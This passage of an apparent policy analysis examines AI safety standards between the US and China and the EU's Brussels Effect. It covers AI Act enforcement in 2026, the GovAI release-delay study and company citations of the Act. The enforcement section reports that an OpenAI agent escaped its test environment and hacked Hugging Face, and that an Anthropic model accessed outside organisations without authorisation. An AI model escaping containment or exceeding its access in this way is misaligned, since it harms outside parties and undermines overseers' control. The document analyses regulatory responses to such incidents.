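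Still, two competitors can both gain from a common rule. If safety testing delayed every new model by 30 days and only American developers had to do it, Chinese developers would gain 30 days on them. If both countries required it, neither would gain time on the other, and both would get safer models. Bank regulators faced much the same dilemma before 1988.

But each government then needs to know that the other is really testing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* calls adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", though it says the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. If each government inspects only its own companies, it may be tempted to go easy on them, as Japan's government did with its banks in the 1990s.

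A standard that depends on two governments is exposed to political changes in either one. American policy changed direction several times between June and September 2026, and countries that had built their own rules around it would have had to keep revising them. In a group of eleven roughly equal members, one government changing its mind would matter much less.

### Why the United States and Britain could agree in 1987

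The American and British governments had an easier task when they agreed on bank capital rules, because neither saw the other as its main competitor. They could settle the terms between themselves and leave other countries' banks, especially Japan's, to bear much of the cost.

The United States and China are each other's main competitors in AI, so no comparable outsider would bear the burden of an agreement between them. In this respect, China's position is closer to Japan's in 1987 than to Britain's. A deal is still possible, since competition from Japan was part of the reason the United States wanted a common rule. But Japan also had a reason to accept it, because its banks needed access to New York and London.

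If Chinese developers need anything from the United States, it is probably advanced chips. In November 2026, the most powerful chip they could buy under an American licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the meeting.

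US chip restrictions could give China a reason to accept a safety standard only if the United States offered to ease them in return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 chip, which suggests that even this offer might be worth less to China than American officials would like.

### What the two governments say about the risks

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a security policy centre in Geneva, identifies four dangers that worry policymakers in both countries and elsewhere:

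- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control

The piece also finds that Chinese and American policy ideas are similar. A Chinese framework has a special tier for advanced systems at around 10^26 computing operations, and a bipartisan American discussion draft would set a comparable threshold. Both countries have some version of pre-release testing and incident reporting.

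Much of this is weaker evidence of agreement between the governments than it looks. The discussion draft is not law, American incident reporting comes from the states of California and New York, and one of the Chinese examples is a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a safety organisation. The federal testing programme is voluntary and mainly about cybersecurity. The list is better evidence that American and Chinese officials could recognise each other's worries than that either side would accept the other's rules.

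The presidents themselves sounded further apart in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi's statement is hard to turn into a rule because, although nearly everyone wants human control, it is difficult to decide what a developer must do to ensure it.

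### What they have agreed to do

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The governments discussed AI alongside tariffs, whereas the 2024 paper on safety institutes had described a scenario in which technical experts would negotiate standards.

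Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in a brief notice, *Urgent* (2026), that the two governments would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House confirmed the dialogue and its timing but called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

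Both sides announced these commitments to talk and to warn. On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, covering how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). That agenda does not oblige anyone to test a model. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

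A working channel would still be useful. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into American computers during a test, a quick warning could help the victims and keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such a channel would also fit the 2024 paper's tentative suggestion that incident response was a promising subject for these two governments. But China could give such a warning without requiring its developers to take any steps to prevent another accident.

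The agreement on military AI is harder to classify. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" could start without human involvement. The narrower rule might allow a drone to choose a target alone once a person had ordered the operation, which the first wording would forbid. Until the two governments publish a text, this is one official's description of a promise. The agreement he described also leaves out the commercial models that most AI standards are about.

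Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The presidents' next chance to settle any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Europe's hopes for a wider deal

The European Commission wants more countries involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times article reporting that Brussels has revived the idea of a worldwide AI agreement since the American midterm elections. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and EU officials hope a weaker Trump will make agreement more likely. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on global rules but expects them to be slow. EU technology chief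 Henna Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

In an open letter described in the same newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Neither the Commission's hopes nor the letter commits the American government to anything. The new Congress could pass a clear national standard for other countries to copy, which would be a considerable change from the secret and voluntary arrangements of 2026. But Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, could veto it, and only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States.

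## How can a large market set rules for companies based elsewhere?

As a host jurisdiction, the European Union can set terms for American AI developers without a treaty, because they want to sell to its 450 million consumers. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU often also changes what companies do in countries where it has no authority.

The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies follow an EU rule worldwide even though only the EU requires it, and de jure when other governments copy the rule into their own law. EU privacy law has had both effects. Many websites now ask visitors everywhere for consent to use their data, and Brazil passed a data protection law inspired by the EU's.

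The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. A company that already meets an EU rule may lobby its own government to adopt it, so that competitors that don't export bear the same cost. But *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) notes that governments often leave their laws unchanged. American companies, for example, follow EU rules on privacy and food safety without any change in American law.

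### Bradford's five conditions

The idea builds on the "California Effect". Companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict environmental rules, and often found it cheaper to make everything they sold in the United States to the same standard. Bradford tries to specify when this happens globally.

A market has to be large to set rules for companies based elsewhere, and its influence on each company depends on how much that company sells there. When the EU regulated the recycling of old cars and the toxic metals in them, Korean and Japanese manufacturers with many European customers adapted. The rule had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU.

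The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who know enough to write workable rules and have the legal power to fine or exclude companies. It has to want strict rules too, because a company that already meets a tougher rule elsewhere will not change for a weaker one. Until the 1980s the United States set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European companies adapted to them. The roles reversed when the EU kept tightening its rules and the United States did not.

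The rule must also apply to something that cannot move away. European consumers mostly stay in Europe however strict the rules on food or chemicals are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to comply.

A company has a reason to follow EU rules outside Europe too if making separate versions of its product is impossible or expensive, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had already cleared, it stopped the deal worldwide, because two companies cannot merge in one market and remain separate in another. For Google, the obstacle was the technical difficulty of isolating the data it collected in Europe. For many chemical companies, it was the cost of running two production processes, and Dow announced that all its products would meet the EU standard.

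Other products and practices are easy to divide by region. Film distributors gave DVDs different region codes, and an employer can follow European rules on working hours in Europe and local rules elsewhere.

### Leave, build a separate version or apply the rule everywhere

Simple algebra shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an American company earns a profit of W outside the EU and E inside it, before the cost of complying with a new EU rule. Developing a compliant product costs C. If the company sells that product only in Europe, it also pays S to maintain a separate version. If it sells the product everywhere, it avoids S but loses L, because the compliant product costs more to make or appeals less to customers elsewhere.

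The table uses invented figures in millions of euros a year. W is 400, E is 100, C is 20, S is 30 and L is 10 unless a row shows a different value.

| | Leave: W | Separate version: W + E − C − S | Rule everywhere: W + E − C − L | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 400 | 450 | 470 | Rule everywhere |
| L rises to 45 | 400 | 450 | 435 | Separate version |
| S falls to 5 | 400 | 475 | 470 | Separate version |
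| C rises to 95 | 400 | 375 | 395 | Leave |
| E falls to 20 | 400 | 370 | 390 | Leave |

Once the company has decided to stay in Europe, only S and L affect which version it sells elsewhere. It earns E and pays C with either version, so it applies the rule everywhere if L is less than S. A larger European market would give the company more reason to stay, but would not make it more likely to change what it sells in Brazil.

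The company leaves if complying brings in less than it costs, which means E is less than C plus the smaller of S and L. With the starting figures, complying costs 30 and brings in 100, so if S and L stay the same, the company would leave only if C rose above 90.

Strict rules can therefore spread less widely than moderate ones. A stricter rule usually raises both C and L. Once L exceeds S, the company makes a separate European version, and if C keeps rising, it eventually leaves the market. The balance can also shift without a change in the law. Bradford points out that companies have an incentive to develop technology that makes their products easier to divide, which would lower S.

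L can even be negative. Bradford (2021) observes in *The European Union in a globalised world* that some companies don't want to tell customers elsewhere that they get less protection than Europeans. If following the EU rule makes those customers trust the product more, the company gains by applying the rule everywhere.

### Why is capital a hard case?

The company in the table loses all its European profit when it leaves. A financial firm may lose much less, because its customers can keep sending it money after it moves. If the company in the table could keep 80% of its European profit by moving its business to another country, it would make 480 by leaving, compared with 470 by applying the rule everywhere. With these figures, it would leave whenever it could keep more than 70%.

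This is why Bradford thinks the Brussels Effect works poorly for finance. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could trade in other financial centres, and if it set very high corporate taxes, companies could incorporate elsewhere. The same problem affects American rules. After the Enron scandal, the United States adopted strict corporate governance rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Years later, scholars still disagreed about whether the act had raised standards worldwide or driven foreign listings away from American stock exchanges.

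The spread of bank capital rules from New York and London seems to contradict this. Bradford answers that countries with lax rules adopted strict ones to attract foreign capital, and so benefited from them. In the Brussels Effect, companies comply reluctantly to avoid losing their European customers. This contrast is probably overstated, since Japanese banks had little choice but to meet the Basel standard if they wanted to stay in New York. Capital is mobile, but firms find it hard to leave a very deep market.

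An AI developer can train a model wherever it likes, so a rule that applied only to training inside the EU would give it a reason to train elsewhere. A rule for every model sold in the EU is much harder to escape, because the customers stay where they are.

### How the EU became a financial rule-maker

Finance is therefore a demanding test of the EU's power, and for a long time the EU did badly. In the early 1990s, European regulators tried to get the United States to adopt their capital standards for securities firms, and the Americans refused. Posner (2009), in *Making Rules for Global Finance*, finds that transatlantic cooperation on securities markets mostly followed American preferences, which Europeans accepted grudgingly, until 2002 and 2003, when the two sides began to accommodate each other.

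Posner argues that when the EU centralised its financial regulation, it changed what companies and officials on both sides of the Atlantic expected and gave Washington reasons to compromise.

*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) describes the same reforms. In the 1980s several important European countries had no independent securities regulator, and some sent stock exchange staff or junior finance ministry officials to international meetings. By 1994 every member state had set up a regulator. In the late 1990s these regulators began to coordinate through a common forum, which later became a formal part of EU policymaking. The EU could then agree on a position and threaten to exclude foreign firms that did not meet its rules.

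The best-known result is that the SEC eventually let foreign companies report under international accounting standards. The EU made those standards compulsory on its exchanges from 2005, and by 2004 American regulators were already working to narrow the differences between them and American rules.

American regulators made other concessions. In 2002 the EU began to require that a single regulator oversee all the operations of a financial conglomerate, including those abroad. American supervision did not meet the EU's test of equivalence. Under pressure from American firms that did business in Europe, American regulators substantially revised their domestic rules. They also exempted European companies from parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

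The accounting case is only a partial example of the Brussels Effect. The EU had not written the international standards, and American companies kept using American ones. The EU mostly gained relief for its own companies from a foreign rule. The Enron scandal may also have affected the timing, since it had damaged the reputation of American accounting shortly before Posner's turning point. The revision of American rules on conglomerates is stronger evidence, because the EU changed how the American government supervised American firms.

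### The disputes after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU and the United States both wrote many new rules, some of which affected each other's firms. In *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure*, Quaglia examines three of the resulting disputes, all of which ended in compromise.

The first began with an EU directive on hedge funds. France and Germany wanted to make it hard for funds based outside the EU to sell to Europeans. Britain, then a member state and home to four-fifths of the EU's hedge fund managers, sided with the United States. About 70% of the industry's assets were managed in North America and only 20% in Europe. The final directive of 2011 was milder and let foreign funds keep selling under individual member states' rules.

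In the dispute over the Volcker Rule, it was the Europeans who objected to a foreign rule. This American rule stopped banks from trading on their own account, and an early version would have covered foreign banks' trades outside the United States. That version also exempted trades in American government bonds but not European ones. The European Commission threatened to treat American bonds the same way in its own law. The final version, issued in 2013, exempted foreign banks' trades that took place entirely abroad and let foreign banks operating in America trade their home countries' bonds.

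The dispute over derivatives shows a limit to Bradford's claim that the stricter regulator prevails. The claim holds when obeying the strict rule also satisfies the lenient one. If the EU bans a chemical and the United States allows it, a manufacturer can leave it out and obey both. But a derivative can be cleared only once, through a clearing house that guarantees payment if one side defaults. If American and EU clearing rules conflict, a bank cannot satisfy both by following the stricter one. In 2013 and 2016, the United States and the EU agreed to accept compliance with each other's rules in many cases.

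Quaglia attributes these settlements largely to financial firms that did business on both sides of the Atlantic and lobbied both governments. AI developers could face a similar conflict. If the EU required access to a model for testing and the American government forbade its export, the developer could not comply with both, however careful it was.

### Does market size count without a capable regulator?

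In *All Politics Is Global*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments get their power over global rules from the size of their internal markets. In his view, only the EU and the United States had large enough markets when he wrote. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he added that global regulation works if the two agree and will otherwise be incomplete. They disagreed about genetically modified crops, for example, and the rest of the world split between their rules.

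Bach and Newman accept that market size matters but think it gives a regulator only potential power. A foreign firm that ignores a rule could lose more in a larger market, but how likely it is to suffer that loss depends on the regulator's capacity. They divide capacity into expertise, clear authority over the subject and the legal power to punish. Capacity is the product of these three, so a regulator that completely lacks one has no capacity.

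The earlier algebra can include this if the company can also stay in Europe and ignore the rule. If the regulator catches it with probability p and shuts it out of the market, its expected loss is p × E. Complying costs 30 with the starting figures, so the company complies only if p is above 30%. A market worth 100 with a 50% chance of exclusion gives an expected loss of 50, so the company complies. A market worth 200 with a 10% chance gives an expected loss of only 20, so it doesn't. Drezner's argument is mainly about E, and Bach and Newman's is mainly about p.

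Their evidence from securities markets is fairly persuasive. In the early 1980s, American stock markets were worth more than four times the five main European markets combined. By 1991 the ratio had fallen below two, yet the United States was still rejecting European demands. The EU gained influence about a decade later, when the ratio had risen back to around 2.4 but European regulators were much better organised.

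They make a similar argument about privacy. In 1999 the United States had about 31,000 secure web servers, which handle data such as credit card details, and Europe had about 9,000. Yet nearly thirty countries adopted privacy rules like the EU's. The EU had specialised regulators who could block data transfers, while several American agencies claimed parts of privacy policy and none took the lead. The United States did better in a dispute over airline passenger records, where its customs officials could stop flights from countries that refused to share them.

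Drezner could reply that the relevant measure is the size of whole economies, not the number of web servers, and that the EU and the United States were roughly equal in size. But his theory would then predict a stalemate, and privacy rules spread mostly in one direction. A more serious weakness in Bach and Newman's argument is that capacity is hard to measure, so it is tempting to infer it from a regulator's success.

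Bradford agrees with them about capacity but disagrees with Drezner about rival standards. Drezner is right that neither government changed its position on genetically modified crops, but Bradford points out that some American farmers follow the EU's stricter rules and grow only crops it has approved, because keeping approved and unapproved crops separate from the field to the customer is difficult and expensive.

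Helleiner and Pagliari add in *The end of an era in international financial regulation?* (2011) that power can come from being home to important firms and investors. China gained a larger role in financial regulation after 2008 because Western banks needed its money, even though its markets were largely closed to foreigners. Helleiner and Pagliari also distinguish influence over others from autonomy, the ability to follow one's own policy without outside pressure. The EU used its autonomy when it required American credit rating agencies to have their ratings endorsed by a European subsidiary.

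If a company builds a separate version of its product for Europe, the EU's rules apply in its own market but have no influence elsewhere. For AI, that would still be a considerable achievement for a jurisdiction with few frontier developers of its own, though it would not benefit people in Kenya or Brazil.

### What did researchers predict for the AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Researchers began forecasting its effects abroad while legislators were still negotiating the text.

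In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the proposed law to have both a de facto and a de jure effect. Its main requirements applied to "high-risk" uses of AI, which by one estimate made up 5–15% of the EU market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were particularly likely to apply the rules worldwide for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software. They were more doubtful about credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional.

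Much of their argument is about S, the cost of a separate version. If a rule affects a basic feature, a developer may have to split its product into two versions early in development and maintain both, which they call "early forking". Applying the rule everywhere would then save a lot of work.

They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act. A government might do so because it thought the Act was good regulation, because the EU promoted it internationally or attached it to trade, or because the country's companies already complied. They considered this more likely in China than in the United States, since China had often borrowed from EU law. They did not expect a rival "Washington Effect", because the United States seemed unlikely to pass stricter rules.

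Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the EU had settled the text, predicted a more limited effect. It agreed that manufacturers would probably build AI into machines and medical devices to a single standard, because running different production lines is expensive. A platform such as LinkedIn, whose users interact across countries, would also find it hard to separate its European systems. But a company that builds a new hiring model for each client could follow the Act in Europe and ignore most of it elsewhere. Foreign companies and governments would also help shape the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone.

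Brookings expected most websites to tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since adding a notice is trivial. In the algebra, S is small here, but L is even smaller. A rule that is cheap to follow can spread as easily as one that is expensive to apply in only some markets, although it may not change much.

Later forecasts were generally more sceptical. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the Act to have less influence than EU privacy law. Many countries lack the expertise to apply its more technical provisions, and some want to develop their own approach. Companies that dislike the rules may also lobby against them abroad. This would be the reverse of Bradford's route from de facto to de jure influence, in which companies that already follow EU rules lobby other governments to adopt them.

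Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thought it too early to measure the effect but expected governments to learn from each other instead of following the EU. In his view, the risks of AI are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, and the Act leaves many details open. He also doubted that a few large companies would dominate AI as they dominate the internet. He may be right about AI products in general, but his doubt is less convincing for frontier models, which come from a small number of developers.

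Crum notes that Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Her book on the subject did not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. The 2022 forecasts have a similar gap because the Commission's proposal was mainly about particular uses of AI. Siegmann and Anderljung, however, discussed "foundation models", large models that other companies build products on. They suggested that developers might make these models meet some EU requirements by default so that their customers could sell in Europe. They also warned that legislators might add rules for such models before the Act became law. The final Act included such rules, which apply directly to the developers of general-purpose AI models, its legal category for models usable for many tasks.

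## What has the EU's market size achieved with frontier AI?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin to enforce them a year later. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission has used them to demand information that most other host governments can only ask for. There is much less evidence that the rules have changed what developers do for people outside Europe.

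### What the Act asks of developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and give it to the authorities or to companies that build products on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It must then test the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's examples of large-scale harm include biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

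The Act states these duties in general terms. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, though the Commission has since written that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. Three of the companies that signed the whole code, OpenAI,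 Google and Anthropic, produced 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which were not on the first list, produced 18.

### How large could a fine be?

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. The €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The fines of up to 7% often mentioned in articles about the Act are for prohibited uses of AI.

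The most the Commission could fine OpenAI in 2026 is roughly $390 million, or 3 percent of its reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The Act uses a company's whole turnover from the previous financial year, including what it earns from other products. The maximum for Google would therefore be about $12 billion, because its parent company had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. In California, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation.

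Losing the EU market would usually cost a developer more than the fine. A developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU would lose more than three times the maximum fine in revenue if it were excluded for a year. But exclusion would also take the model away from European customers, so the Commission has reason to avoid it too.

The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office and a developer discuss the developer's practices. A fine takes much longer. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. It also lets a company see the file and answer preliminary findings. By contrast, the American government took Fable 5 offline within a day with only a letter.

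### Enforcement from August to November

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

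The first formal requests for information went out on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so was in a good position to know, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Sources differ on the date because the news came out in stages. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a reporter for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September, quotes a written statement by Virkkunen.

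According to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. The safety enforcement was narrower. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, while the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out companies with which it had been in close contact for months.

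The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. The duty to publish the form had already applied to new models for a year, yet many developers had published only brief information or none. Wanting to sell in Europe was evidently not enough to make all of them comply.

On security, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not answering.

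*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the Euronews report. Five days earlier, the Commission had called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

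By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In the enforcement reported so far, the Commission has asked companies questions but has not required an evaluation or imposed a restriction or a fine. Still, it can punish a company for not answering, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. The Commission has that power because the EU wrote a law for a market that the companies want to stay in.

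### Does the Act cover models that nobody can buy?

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Internal use matters legally because the Act's duties fall on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which roughly means supplying it to someone there in the course of business. A model that only OpenAI's staff in San Francisco use may never meet that test.

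Two exemptions strengthen the case against coverage. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach, and both July incidents happened during tests.

The text also supports arguments on the other side. One of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that help courts interpret it) exempts models that a company uses only internally, if the work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act may cover other internal uses. If a developer relies on an unreleased model to build or run what it sells in Europe, that model is arguably essential to the product. A model that breaks into another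 company's computers may also affect people's rights.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) considers several other ways the Act could cover AI that companies keep in-house. For example, the Act applies to AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and to organisations there that use AI systems in their work. But these routes concern AI systems, so the duties for general-purpose models need a separate argument. Pistillo calls the whole question open, and Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house.

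OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. A plausible middle position is that the Act covers research models closely linked to a product on sale in Europe but probably not those without any such link, though only a court can settle this.

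California avoided the problem with SB 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. California can do this easily because the companies are there, whereas the EU's authority over a company in San Francisco comes mostly from what the company sells in Europe.

The dispute would matter less if developers released every strong model quickly. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a developer could keep a model in-house indefinitely, for instance to design and train its successors. If nobody in Europe can buy a model, its profit from the EU market, E in the previous section's algebra, is zero. The developer then loses nothing in the EU by ignoring European rules for that model, unless the Act covers it and the Commission can fine the company.

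Europeans could still be harmed, since an agent that escapes onto the internet can reach computers in the EU even if its developer has no customers there. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, the EU could end up closely supervising weaker models while the more dangerous ones remain outside its reach. Strict duties for models on sale might also make internal use slightly more attractive.

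### How often do developers withhold models from Europe?

Developers can also release a model in the United States and hold it back from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measured how often this happened across 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each European release with the American one and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

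Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study found 68 cases in total. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model of the day. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus there through its web app, but European software developers could use the model through the API as soon as Americans could.

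The GovAI researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially when companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models.

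Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the wording of the laws probably does not explain the difference between 11% and 7%. The study points to how regulators applied them. EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify what it meant for language models. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because the rules became clearer or because the companies had more to gain from selling everywhere. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

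The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. This counts somewhat against the claim that the Act keeps frontier models out of Europe, but the study period is a poor test of that claim. The duties for general-purpose models applied in only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ends. A developer worried about fines would have had little reason to hold a model back before then.

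The comparison with American releases also misses delays that affect both markets. If a developer spent an extra month on safety tests to satisfy the EU and released the model everywhere a month late, the study would record no delay. A low rate of delays is therefore consistent both with an Act that changes nothing and with one that changes releases worldwide. The main figures also leave out models that companies offer only to selected partners, such as Mythos. The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

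The older delays are more informative about the Brussels Effect, because they show that developers can separate Europe from other markets. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence for the image-processing models did not cover people and companies based in the EU. Meta could not stop Europeans from downloading the files, but it could withhold permission to use them. In these cases data protection law had considerable influence in Europe but did not prevent Americans from getting the models.

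### What does it mean when a company cites the Act?

The broadest evidence of influence outside Europe comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed what 2,973 companies worldwide disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation describes this as a Brussels Effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible, and strongest where companies have market reasons to align with EU rules.

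The 47% is a share of a fairly small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those refer to the Act. The number of companies at each step in the table is an estimate from multiplying these percentages.

| Group | Calculation | Companies, approximately | Share of all 2,973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% of 2,973 | 386 | 13% |
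| Cite the AI Act in it | 53% of 386 | 205 | 7% |
| Cite it and have headquarters outside the EU | 47% of 205 | 96 | 3% |
| Of these, American | 35% of 96 | 34 | 1% |

About 96 companies outside the EU cite the Act, and nearly 40% of them are information technology firms. One in five American IT firms in the data cites it.

Citing the Act is weak evidence of the Brussels Effect, though. Hajdari's article states that nearly half of the companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company's headquarters don't determine whether the Act applies. As the same article later explains, the Act covers an American company that sells an AI system in the EU. Such a company may cite the Act because it has to obey it in Europe and still treat its customers in Brazil differently. Data on whether companies apply the same measures in countries where the Act does not bind them would be better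 evidence.

Companies that mention the Act tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight, and to be open about the data they use. Non-EU companies that cite it do better on these basics than EU ones. But companies that already take governance seriously may be more likely to mention the Act. Detailed checks are much rarer. Only 12.4% of all companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

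*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article about the same data, is optimistic about the Act's reach but warns that influence is different from impact. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services. Most of the companies in the data use AI or build products with it, so the analysis reveals little about the few that train frontier models.

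### Has any developer changed its practice worldwide?

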